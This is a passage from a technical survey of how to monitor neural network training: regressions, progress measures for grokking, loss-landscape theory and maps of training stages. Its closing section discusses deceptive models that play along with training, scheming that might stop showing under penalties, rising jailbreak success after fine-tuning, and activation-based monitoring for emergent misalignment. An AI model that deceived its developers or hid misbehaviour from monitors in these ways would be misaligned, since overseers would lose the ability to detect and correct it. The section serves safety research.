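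An experiment supports the first explanation. Training the final checkpoint on 10 billion more tokens with evenly spread masking rates raised MMLU from 29.8 to 41.6 percent, while continued heavy masking on the same data lowered it to 28.0 percent. The evidence for the second explanation is mainly timing. Independence loss fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the next training stage, but that stage changed the masking, the data, the learning rate and the independence penalty's formula all at once. The loss then rose to 2.86 during instruction tuning, and the developers could not explain why.

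Timing alone is weak evidence here because the masking share rose throughout the run, so a metric that changed direction at any point would have coincided with some value of it. The problem had not appeared in small trials either, where the two masking schedules performed almost equally well with a model of about 1 billion parameters.

### What to record

To recognise these causes, an overseer needs a log of the learning rate, the data mixture and every other scheduled setting at each checkpoint, alongside the metrics. Steerling-8B's learning rate was constant while both regressions developed, so logging it alone would not have explained them. The log should also include optimizer resets and batch size changes, since they can cause spikes too.

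Tests should be most frequent just after a scheduled change. In De Lange and colleagues' experiment, testing at every step gave a worst average accuracy of 0.5 percent, but testing every 1,000 steps would have given 3.6 percent. The tests should cover old material, new material and general abilities such as in-context learning, because loss on the new text can improve while performance on the old material and general abilities drops. It also takes little compute to track how far the weights have moved since the change.

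Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints helps identify noise from a high learning rate. If a score has dropped in the latest checkpoint but not in the average, noise is a plausible cause. However, an average that spans a change of data mixes weights from before and after the change and can hide a real drop.

When two settings change together, only separate runs can distinguish their effects. For OLMo-2-1B, one run could lower the learning rate on the original data, and another could introduce the curated data at the old rate. Both runs would have to start from the same weights and optimizer state, so a developer who wants this option must save both before the change.

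## Progress measures and how early they warn

Progress measures track a mechanism inside the network and are meant to signal a change before it shows in behaviour, whereas a log of training settings can help explain a regression after it has appeared. If these measures work, an overseer could tell during a flat or falling stretch whether an improvement is coming. Researchers have tested them mainly on grokking and on copying in small transformers, where the warning has ranged from thousands of training steps to almost none.

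### Hidden progress on parity

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea with a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the correct output is the product of the values at a few fixed positions, which the network has to discover. It gets no partial credit, because the product of the values at any other set of positions is uncorrelated with the answer. If three positions matter, a guess that includes only two of them scores no better than one that includes none.

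Networks stayed near chance for a long time and then improved abruptly. Two results suggest that they were not searching at random. A random search would sometimes succeed near the start, but none of a million trials did. Networks that began with the same weights also tended to succeed at about the same time, even when they trained on different examples.

The average gradient explains how they made progress. Suppose the correct answer is the product of two of five inputs. A single neuron adds up all five and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts its weights so that its output correlates better with the correct answer. Averaged over all 32 combinations of input values, the gradient is 0.19 in size for each relevant weight and 0.06 for each irrelevant one. The gradient therefore distinguishes the relevant inputs even though the neuron cannot compute their product.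 In small batches, noise hides this difference, so the network has to accumulate it over many steps.

Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure grew during the plateau, and its growth distinguished training on the real task from training on noise. They also proved that a simplified network's error rate stays at or above 49 percent for almost all of the time before it succeeds, even though its relevant weights grow throughout.

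### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) derived the measures in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* by reverse-engineering a one-layer transformer. They had trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs. The trained network represented numbers as angles, which suits the task because angles wrap around after a full turn, as the sums do at 113.

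At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network computes the sine and cosine of the angles for both inputs and combines them with standard identities. For example, multiplying the two cosines and subtracting the product of the two sines gives the cosine of the combined angle. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a logit of approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

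where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum.

A single frequency would leave some wrong answers almost tied with the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, because 8 × 14 = 112, one short of the 113 steps in a full turn. The network used five "key frequencies": 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, that wrong answer would score 1.40 in total and the correct one 5.

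Removing any key frequency from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 percent. Nanda and colleagues turned these two tests into progress measures. To compute restricted loss, they keep only the parts of the logits that belong to the rotation algorithm at the key frequencies, which shows how well the algorithm would do by itself. To compute excluded loss, they remove the key frequencies and measure the loss on the training examples, which shows how well the network can still answer from memory.

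### The three phases of grokking

Each training step used all of the network's training examples, so one epoch, or pass through the data, was one step. Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases.

| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
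| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually replaced memorized answers with the rotation algorithm, although its training and test losses hardly moved. Weight decay seems to have driven the change, since the algorithm needs smaller weights than memorization. The test loss dropped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed the remaining memorization. The algorithm had formed well before then, but memorization was still interfering with it.

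Once restricted loss began to change, it kept moving in the same direction, whereas excluded loss fell and then rose. That rise was a sign of success because the network was coming to depend on the key frequencies. An overseer who treated every rising loss as damage would have mistaken the most productive part of the run for a problem.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the sudden improvement would come. Their measures were also specific to small networks doing one task.

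### How much notice the measures give

In the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. Other measures change too late to give warning. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, examined 29 transformers that learned to add modulo 97. They defined the onset of grokking as the first step at which test accuracy reached 95 percent, which ranged from 6,500 to 21,000. The effective rank of one weight matrix fell most steeply about 900 steps after onset. They also counted how many directions each weight matrix needed to keep the network's outputs within 10 percent. This count fell from at least 27 to between 8 and 13, but only while test accuracy was rising.

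*ILDR* (2026) proposes a detector based on how cleanly the classes separate, and notes that the overall size of the weights also tends to shift at or after the transition. Low rank did not seem to cause grokking, since 15 of 20 runs failed to grok when Mehendale and Chopra capped the rank of the embeddings.

A measure can change early without being a useful warning. In one study's fully connected networks, neurons became more periodic before grokking, as one would expect from the rotation algorithm, but they also did so in every network that never grokked. Researchers who examined only the successful runs would have mistaken this change for an early warning.

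*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) applied the established measures to a different task. A network with four hidden layers had to say whether two whole numbers from 0 to 47 had the same parity, meaning both were even or both were odd. The correct answers form a checkerboard on a 48-by-48 grid, so Lin and Wang calculated restricted loss from the part of the network's output that matched this pattern. They examined saved checkpoints from four runs that clearly grokked, with random seeds 2, 4, 9 and 21.

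Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. Lin and Wang recorded results every 25 epochs at that stage, so the warning came only two measurements ahead. In an example run, the network had fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95 percent test accuracy at about epoch 9,625. Excluded loss fell and then rose, but only around the time of the transition. The measures based on Barak and colleagues' work did no better. The distance the weights had moved levelled off early, and the checkerboard pattern appeared in the last hidden layer only as the network began to generalize.

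The amount of notice also depends on which event researchers use as the endpoint, because a later endpoint makes any signal look earlier. Lin and Wang used the first fall in test loss. Mehendale and Chopra date grokking to 95 percent accuracy, and *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires 98 percent in three consecutive tests. Lin and Wang's runs were also unusual, since only 105 of the 1,000 they screened had a long plateau followed by a sharp and successful transition. Still, two measurements is very little notice on a plateau of thousands of epochs.

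Lin and Wang found an earlier change by intervening on weight decay. They copied the network at many points on the plateau, raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, returned it to its original value and let each copy finish training. In copies made early on, the size of the adjustment had no consistent effect on when the network generalized. From around epoch 5,000 in the example run, larger increases reliably made the network generalize sooner and larger decreases made it generalize later. This pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90 percent.

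However, to detect the pattern in that one run, the researchers had to train 3,310 copies until they generalized. The pattern shows that something had changed inside the network during the plateau, but an overseer could not have used it as a warning at the time.

### Separating the representation from the readout

Computing restricted loss requires knowing the algorithm the network learns, but the measures in *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) require only the correct labels. The paper divides a network into an encoder, which produces the last hidden representation, and a readout, the final layer that converts that representation into logits. Either part can cause poor test accuracy.

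Their main measure of the representation is its critical dimension. They project the representations onto randomly chosen directions and find the smallest number of directions at which a linear classifier can still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower value means the classes are easier to separate. To test the readout, they fit a new linear probe to the same representation and compare its accuracy with the network's own. They also measure label alignment, which is high when examples with the same label have similar representations. High alignment helps gradient descent on the readout learn those labels quickly.

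Chou and colleagues applied these measures to modular addition, sparse parity and a task that combines rearrangements of five objects. In all three, between 5 and 50 percent of the total fall in critical dimension on test examples came before grokking began, depending on the task and the type of network. Label alignment in the same period was much higher on training examples than on test examples. The representation was therefore improving slowly while the readout adapted to the training set.

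In a well-known example of grokking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the representation got worse before test accuracy rose, as shown by a fall in the probe's accuracy and an increase in critical dimension. Earlier researchers had produced this example by multiplying the starting weights by more than four and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Both the delay in test accuracy and the deterioration disappeared with ordinary starting weights and more data, which shows that the unusual setup caused them. This doesn't show how much of the delay came from the worse representation, because the readout was overfitting at the same time.

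Chou and colleagues found another temporary regression in a network trained with some deliberately wrong labels. Its test accuracy rose, fell and rose again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. While test accuracy was falling, critical dimension increased and label alignment declined, but the probe's accuracy stayed level. As test accuracy recovered, the representation became more closely aligned with the noisy training labels than with the correct ones, so it had not returned to its earlier state. All of these effects disappeared when they removed the wrong labels.

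### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient requires neither a known algorithm nor a chosen task. It estimates how many ways there are to change a network's weights without raising its loss. Near a solution, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

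where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in the examples below. With two weights, the volume is an area.

| Loss near the solution | Coefficient $\lambda$ | Shrinkage in area when $\epsilon$ falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ (a bowl) | 1 | 100-fold |
| $w_1^2$ (a trough) | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| $w_1^4$ (a flatter trough) | 1/4 | 3.2-fold |

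The trough has a lower coefficient than the bowl because $w_2$ can change freely. Researchers often treat the coefficient as a measure of complexity, since a network is simpler in this sense when fewer of its weights must be set precisely.

Nobody can calculate these volumes for a transformer. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the coefficient by sampling weights near each checkpoint with small noisy steps that favour low loss. The estimate is proportional to the average loss of these samples minus the checkpoint's own loss. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum, which a network in mid-training has not reached, but Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by keeping the samples close to the checkpoint.

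They placed boundaries between stages wherever the curve of estimates briefly levelled off. In a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, this gave five stages:

- Up to step 900, the model learned which token tends to follow which.
- Up to step 6,500, it learned common phrases and began to use the positions of tokens.
- Up to step 8,500, it formed heads that attend to the previous token.
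- Up to step 17,000, it formed induction heads, which build on those earlier heads.
- In the last stage, they found no significant change. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists its main developments as undetermined.

The coefficient rose during most stages but fell in the third, while the model was gaining a useful component. Hoogland and colleagues could not fully explain the fall.

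A smaller transformer, trained to infer a linear function from examples in its prompt, showed a clearer reversal. The coefficient fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000, as many weights in the normalization layers went to zero. Performance kept improving on typical prompts but worsened on prompts with unusually large inputs. A fall in the coefficient can therefore accompany a real regression, but the fall alone doesn't show whether the network has reached a simpler solution or become less robust.

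A small experiment posted on a forum in 2026 cast more doubt on the coefficient as a way to detect circuits. The network had to compress several features into two dimensions. In the textbook account, the effective rank of its weights stays at about 1.81 and then jumps to 2.00, but only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings and different seeds did this. In the runs with a clean jump, the coefficient was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. But it drifted about three times as much in a setting where no jump occurred, and it did not respond to the features, which had formed much earlier. A change in the coefficient may justify a closer look at a checkpoint, but it is poor evidence that a circuit has formed.

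### The objection from hindsight

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually work out the finished model's mechanism, define a progress measure from it and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss, for example, depends on the key frequencies. Mehendale and Chopra's fully connected networks used different frequencies between runs, so someone watching a new run might not know which ones to keep until it had finished. The attention progress measure for the moving-window sum likewise requires the correct attention pattern. Researchers who try enough candidate measures can also find some that happened to change before a known event.

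Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, object that existing measures describe properties of networks that generalize without proving that those properties are necessary. For modular arithmetic, they propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers. It is easy to compute, but it gives no advance warning because it changes almost exactly as the test loss does. Their formal definition of a progress measure doesn't require advance warning. It includes any function of the weights that shows whether the event is occurring, so the test loss itself would qualify.

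A progress measure can be derived from theory in advance. Barak and colleagues derived theirs from the gradient at the start of training, and Kumar and Sankaranarayanan list proofs of hidden progress for networks that learn to imitate another network. But these proofs cover tasks whose solution is already known.

The local learning coefficient and critical dimension do not require a known mechanism. But Hoogland and colleagues found their stage boundaries first and then looked for changes in the model that coincided with them. They also had to smooth the curve, and recognizing that it has levelled off is hard until later checkpoints are available. Their method is better suited to dividing a finished run into stages than to forecasting the course of a current one.

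The most direct reply is to learn a mechanism from some models, fix a rule, and test that rule on new models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did this for induction, which depends on an attention head that attends to the previous token. In 30 two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language, the ability to copy repeated text appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head's score crossed a set threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the runs crossed it in almost the same order as they gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977). The best threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

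Howe then held the rule fixed, including its 300-step forecast window, and applied it to new runs. The ability appeared within the window in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different language. The rule gave no false alarms in six further runs that could not learn induction.

The rule failed when Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. It raised false alarms in all ten runs that could not learn induction. When the rule also required early signs of copying in the model's output, the false alarms disappeared and the median notice was still 1,900 steps. Halving the learning rate also more than doubled the 975-step gap. A proportional rule fitted better. The warning came about 84 percent of the way to the event, so a warning at step 5,000 would imply success at about step 5,930. The proportional rule held in all five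 runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

Measures that do not rely on a known mechanism did worse in Howe's grokking experiments. One that needed no labels seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice, but it raised false alarms in new runs and turned out to have mostly been detecting the experimenters' changes to training. Another forecaster, tuned to avoid false alarms on ordinary runs, largely stopped working when the training recipe changed. An overseer would therefore have to retest a measure after changing the recipe, and also test it on runs where the ability it is meant to predict cannot appear.

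These results weaken the objection for mechanisms that recur from model to model. The previous-token head also formed before induction in Pythia and two generations of OLMo models. But if nobody has traced the mechanism behind an ability, there is still nothing specific to monitor.

Howe's rules also forecast only the appearance of an ability. Late in the training of Pythia 70M, the smallest Pythia model Howe examined, the induction-head score fell from 0.93 to 0.36. None of the rules predicted this regression, although the measurements showed it.

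## Whether any measure can improve at every step

An overseer would ideally have a measure that improves at every step of a healthy run, so that any decline would signal a problem. Few of the measures described so far behave this way, and those that do, such as attention progress in the moving-window task, apply to one small task. They are rare because training works to reduce the loss, while other quantities can improve or worsen as the weights change, as a short calculation shows.

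### When a measure moves with the loss

In gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, the weights move at a rate equal to minus the gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$. If $f$ is any other smooth measure that should fall, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2, \qquad \frac{df}{dt} = -\nabla f\cdot\nabla L .$$

The first expression is never positive, so the loss never rises. The second is negative only while the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees. For a measure that should rise, the same condition applies to $-f$.

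The condition can fail with only two weights. Let the loss be $L = \tfrac12(10x^2 + y^2)$, with both weights starting at 1. The loss is a bowl with no saddle point, and training involves no noise. Let $f = (x-y)^2$, which measures how far apart the weights are. During training, $x$ shrinks as $e^{-10t}$ and $y$ as $e^{-t}$.

| Time | $x$ | $y$ | Loss | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.50 | 0 |
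| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The measure $f$ is zero, its best value, at the start and at the end, but it is worst when the loss has fallen by 94 percent. Its rate of change is $-2(x-y)(10x-y)$, which is positive while $x$ is between $y/10$ and $y$. The measure gets worse because the two weights learn at different speeds. If the 10 in the loss were a 1, $f$ would stay at zero. The two-mode linear network reversed for the same reason, but a reversal does not require a saddle point, since the bowl has none.

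Some measures fall throughout training. Any increasing function of the training loss does, but it adds no information beyond the loss itself. The squared distance from the solution, $x^2+y^2$, also falls throughout in the bowl, but an overseer would have to know the solution in advance to compute it. In a network whose loss is not bowl-shaped, even this distance can grow. The loss on unseen text can also rise, because its gradient can point in a different direction from that of the training loss.

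### What finite steps and momentum change

Even the training loss can rise when steps have finite size. In the bowl, this happens when the learning rate $\eta$ is above 0.2, the stability limit for a curvature of 10. In a network, the rise is often brief, as in the catapult example.

Momentum can raise the loss even in continuous time, much as a ball can roll past the bottom of a valley and up the other side. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, give the equations of motion for gradient descent with momentum. From these it follows that the loss changes at the rate

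$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\eta(1-\beta)\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 - \eta\beta\, m\cdot\nabla L ,$$

where $m$ is the running average of past gradients and $\beta$ sets how long it remembers them. The last term is positive when the current gradient opposes the average. In this idealized setting, the quantity that always falls is the loss plus $\tfrac{\eta\beta}{2(1-\beta)}\lVert m\rVert^2$, which resembles the ball's total energy. Weight decay is another reason for the loss to rise, since it pulls the weights towards zero whether or not that helps the predictions.

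### The loss along the averaged path

Full-batch gradient descent often trains at the edge of stability, where the weights swing back and forth across a valley while the loss fluctuates. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes the smooth path that remains after averaging out the swings.

Suppose the weights are displaced by a distance $x$ from their average position $\bar w$, along the direction $u$ in which the loss curves most sharply. If $S$ is the sharpness, the gradient there is approximately

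$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + xS\,u + \tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S .$$

The middle term changes sign with each swing, so it cancels over time. The last term does not, because $x^2$ is never negative, and it pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. When sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, the swings grow until this push brings sharpness back below $2/\eta$, and then the swings shrink.

Averaging over the swings gives an equation for the smooth path, called the central flow:

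$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$. Cohen and colleagues chose the value of $\sigma^2$ that stops sharpness from rising above $2/\eta$. This has the same effect as removing from the gradient the part that would raise sharpness. If $g$ is the part that remains, the loss along the flow changes at the rate $-\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$, so it never rises. The same argument works when the weights swing along several directions at once.

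This result applies only to the training loss *at the averaged weights*. The smoothed loss curve on a training dashboard instead averages the losses at the actual weights. That curve is higher by about $\sigma^2/\eta$, and it can rise if the swings grow. For example, with $\eta = 0.01$, if the loss at the averaged weights falls from 0.50 to 0.49 while $\sigma^2$ grows from 0.0001 to 0.0003, the smoothed curve rises from 0.51 to 0.52.

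The result also does not cover other measures. In the bowl, sharpness is 10, so a learning rate below 0.2 produces no lasting oscillations to average out. The central flow is then ordinary gradient flow, and $f$ still rises to 0.49 before it falls.

The proof also applies to the idealized flow, and the evidence that real networks follow it comes from experiments. Cohen and colleagues tested six kinds of small network, using all the training data at each step. The match was close in many settings, but it was worse with high learning rates, large spikes and activation functions with sharp corners. It was also generally worse with cross-entropy, the loss used for language models, than with squared error.

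Adaptive optimizers weaken the guarantee further. Cohen and colleagues found no obvious quantity that always falls along the flow for Scalar RMSProp, a simplified adaptive optimizer. Regis and Chewi have since derived central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW (Adam with weight decay), and the AdamW flow closely tracked the training of a small network. But they show that the flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, is not a constrained gradient flow, so the proof for gradient descent does not carry over.

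### How long an average should be

Even with these limits, averaging the weights can help an overseer recognize oscillation, as it helps with noise from a high learning rate. Cohen and colleagues suggest a running average as a practical way to estimate the smooth path, since calculating the path directly would take far too much computation for a large model.

The average has to cover more steps than the fluctuations last but fewer than the underlying progress takes. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, derives the central flow for a steep valley whose floor slopes gently, by an amount proportional to a small number $\varepsilon$. The weights swing across the valley at every step, sharpness rises and falls in cycles of roughly $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ steps, and the drift along the floor takes roughly $1/\varepsilon$ steps. If $\varepsilon$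 is 0.0001, these times are about 1, 100 and 10,000 steps, ignoring constants. An average over about 1,000 steps would suit this case, because ten steps would remove the swings but leave the cycles, and 10,000 would blur the progress itself.

Berthier's derivation is not a rigorous proof, and its prediction fails in some artificial examples. It also assumes full-batch training, so the figures are a guide to how the timescales separate and cannot be used as settings for a language model.

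### How a threshold makes change look sudden

The way a change is scored can make it look more sudden. Accuracy counts an answer as right if its logit difference is above zero, however slightly. Suppose the logit differences on a set of prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, and their average rises at a constant rate.

| Average logit difference | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
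|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 2% | 50% | 98% | 100% |

The model improves by the same amount from each column to the next, but nearly all the gain in accuracy comes in the middle of the table. Accuracy distorts declines in the same way. If the average falls from 0.25 to −0.25, accuracy drops from 84 to 16 percent, but an equal fall from 1.5 to 1.0 leaves it at almost 100 percent. A threshold can therefore hide the start of a decline and exaggerate its later part.

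Tasks that require many correct steps in a row have a similar effect. If a model has to get 20 tokens right and its errors are independent, a drop in per-token accuracy from 98 to 95 percent cuts the share of fully correct answers from 67 to 36 percent.

It helps to record the logit difference or per-token accuracy alongside any pass-or-fail score, because these measures give smoother curves, though they may not improve steadily. In Pythia 160M, the average logit difference on the name task fell below zero along with accuracy, so the pass-or-fail threshold did not cause that regression. Some sudden improvements also do not come from a threshold. In the moving-window task, the loss itself dropped sharply after the plateau.

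### Measures that cannot fall

A measure that never gets worse is easy to build, but it cannot warn of a regression. The best score so far, for example, would have stayed at about 50 percent or above throughout Pythia 160M's dip on the name task. The total distance the weights have travelled also only increases, whether the model is learning or deteriorating.

A developer could instead force a useful measure to improve by removing the part of each update that would make it worse. The measure would then be a training target, and its steady improvement would no longer be independent evidence that the model was healthy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this problem for models trained on human preferences, where a proxy chosen because it correlates with quality in the training data may stop correlating with it under strong optimization.

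### Limits on the size of a reversal

If reversals are unavoidable, an overseer could still use a limit on how large or how long they normally are. A fall beyond the limit would then justify an investigation. Gradient flow does provide a crude limit on size. If the gradient of $f$ is never longer than $G$, then $f$ changes at a rate of at most $G\lVert\nabla L\rVert$, and a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

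$$|f(t) - f(0)| \le G\sqrt{t\,\big(L(0) - L(t)\big)} .$$

In the bowl, $G$ is about 1.97 up to the time when $f$ peaks, so the limit is 2.27, nearly five times the actual rise of 0.49. The limit is also loose on a long plateau. If the loss falls by only 0.01 over a time of 100, the square root is 1, and $f$ can still change by as much as $G$. A nearly flat loss therefore does not rule out a large internal change if the plateau lasts long enough.

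The inequality also does not guarantee recovery, since $f$ could rise and stay high. It does not hold for Adam in this form, and an overseer would rarely know $G$ for a measure such as a circuit score.

More is known about reversals in sharpness. *Edge Flow* (2026) models gradient descent with swings that respond to sharpness only after a delay. The delay makes sharpness overshoot $2/\eta$ and then oscillate around it by shrinking amounts, much as it does in real networks. In Berthier's model, the size of these fluctuations is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller makes them ten times smaller, but each lasts ten times as many steps. These models predict the typical shape and scale of a reversal in one quantity, but neither gives a limit for effective rank or task performance.

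Earlier runs can supply a more practical limit. In Dahiya and Blondin's ten runs of Pythia 160M, accuracy on the name task never fell below 14.7 percent. If an eleventh run were trained the same way and differed from the others only randomly, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of falling below that limit. An accuracy of 10 percent would therefore be unusual, though not proof of a fault. Setting such a limit requires repeated runs, and the limit applies only to runs that use the same training recipe.

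### Reading several measures together

A second measure can distinguish two stages of training at which the first has the same value. In the bowl, $f$ is about 0.135 both at time 0.055, while rising, and at time 1, while falling. The loss is 2.12 at the first time and 0.07 at the second, so the two numbers together identify the stage of training.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) automated this approach in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. At each checkpoint they computed 14 statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and the spread of their singular values. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that every checkpoint belongs to one of a few unobserved, or latent, states. Each state has its own typical statistics and probabilities of leading to the others. The fitted model maps the routes that training takes through these states.

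With a map like this, an overseer could see how far a run had progressed and which change to expect next. They could also see when a run had left the usual route, even if no single statistic looked alarming. This works best if the stages always come in the same order. In 40 runs of ResNet18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-100 dataset, every run passed through the same five states in the same order. Forty small networks trained on MNIST also shared a single route.

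Forty transformers trained on addition modulo 113 all began in the same state and eventually reached a state with low loss, but they took three different paths out of the first state. In the table, the decrease in the size of the weights is given in standard deviations, and generalization is defined as accuracy above 90 percent on unseen examples.

| Next state | Runs | Fall in the size of the weights | Average epoch of generalization |
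|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the low-loss state | 2 | 1.68 | 1,810 |
| State 2 | 34 | 0.59 | 2,950 |
| State 5 | 4 | 2.08 | 5,450 |

The runs that generalized fastest had a moderate fall in weight size, and runs with smaller or larger falls generalized more slowly. An overseer who treated a larger fall as better would have favoured the slowest group. But only two runs took the fastest route, so the evidence for an ideal size of fall is weak.

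Hu and colleagues call an optional state a detour if runs that spend more time in it converge later. Where runs could take different routes through the states, the share of time spent in each state accounted for 90 to 98 percent of the variation in convergence time. On CIFAR-100, where every run took the same route, the figure was 9 percent. The high figures are not forecasts, because Hu and colleagues calculated the shares over entire runs, including the time after convergence, so a run that converges late automatically spends a smaller share of its time in the final state.

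The order of stages also depended on the training recipe, so a map made for one recipe may be wrong for another. When the researchers added layer normalization to the addition network and used smaller batches, the forks disappeared and the network converged about 30 times faster. When they removed batch normalization and residual connections from ResNet18, its single route split in two. Runs on the faster branch converged after 3,530 steps on average, and runs on the slower branch after 7,260.

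The main obstacle to mapping a large language model's training is the number of runs required. The statistics also describe only weights, excluding embeddings and normalization layers, so they could miss a change in the representations. Since the routes diverged early in training, Hu and colleagues suggest comparing the early part of a few runs to see whether a recipe is unstable. They leave open whether a map learned from small models would work for larger ones, as a developer who can afford only one full run would need it to.

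## Monitoring a model for unwanted change while it trains

A developer who can do only one full training run has no earlier runs to compare it with, but can still test each checkpoint for specific unwanted changes, such as a loss of honesty. These changes can occur even when the training data look harmless. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained three language models to avoid harmful answers and then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. After the fine-tuning, one kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, worked 43.6 percent of the time, up from 2.7 percent.

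### The case for looking before the end

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) that developers need to see how a model's internal structure responds to training. Without that feedback, they would have to get the structure right on the first try.

The essay considers it relatively easy to work out what one attention head does, harder to show that no part of a model does anything dangerous, and hardest to show this if the model is deceptive. A deceptive model understands how training works and plays along to influence the result. It would not need to know how the monitoring tools work. It could behave well until something very unusual happened, and rarely think about deception in the meantime.

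Hubinger suspects that the only chance of catching a deceptive model is to follow its training closely enough to notice when the planning starts. An easier option is to check for a precursor. If deception requires planning far ahead, for example, a developer could try to ensure that the model plans only a short way ahead. This fails if a model can become deceptive without the precursor.

A proposal from 2026 would have outside evaluators test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and review what the developer noticed and changed during the run. It mainly targets scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer does not want. Early in reinforcement learning, a model that games its training would probably have to reason about this in writing, because the strategy is new to it. With practice it might no longer need to, and penalties on long answers would discourage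 it from doing so. Training would also penalize the misbehaviour that the developer notices. If this taught the model to misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice, the final model would look safer than an earlier checkpoint without being safer.

This argument is speculative. Its proponent is very uncertain and sees only a little over a 50 percent chance that scheming would be detectable during training but much harder to detect afterwards. Nobody has yet found a scheming model that arose in ordinary training, so evaluators cannot confirm that their tests would work. Sharing training data would also expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets, although evaluators could start with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

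If a property is easy to test in the final model, its history during training does not matter. For example, a model that used slurs halfway through training is acceptable in this respect if it no longer uses them. One reader of Hubinger's essay commented that it shows how far interpretability still is from many of its important targets, and doubted that more such research would be a good use of most researchers' time.

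### Seven directions in the starting model

Researchers can deliberately produce emergent misalignment, an unwanted change in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task, such as giving bad medical advice, becomes broadly harmful. Behavioural tests can detect it, but repeating them at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute because the model has to answer many questions and another model has to grade the answers.

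Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, developed a cheaper check based on activations. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that tell the model to show it and five that tell it to do the opposite, and combined each instruction with the same 30 questions. This gave 150 activations of each kind, all from one layer and from the last token before the model's answer. The direction for trait $t$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

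$$d_t = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}\rVert}.$$

They calculated these directions once, before fine-tuning. Every 10 steps during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations and measured how far this average had moved along each direction since the start:

$$\Delta s_t = \big(\bar h^{\text{now}} - \bar h^{\text{start}}\big)\cdot d_t .$$

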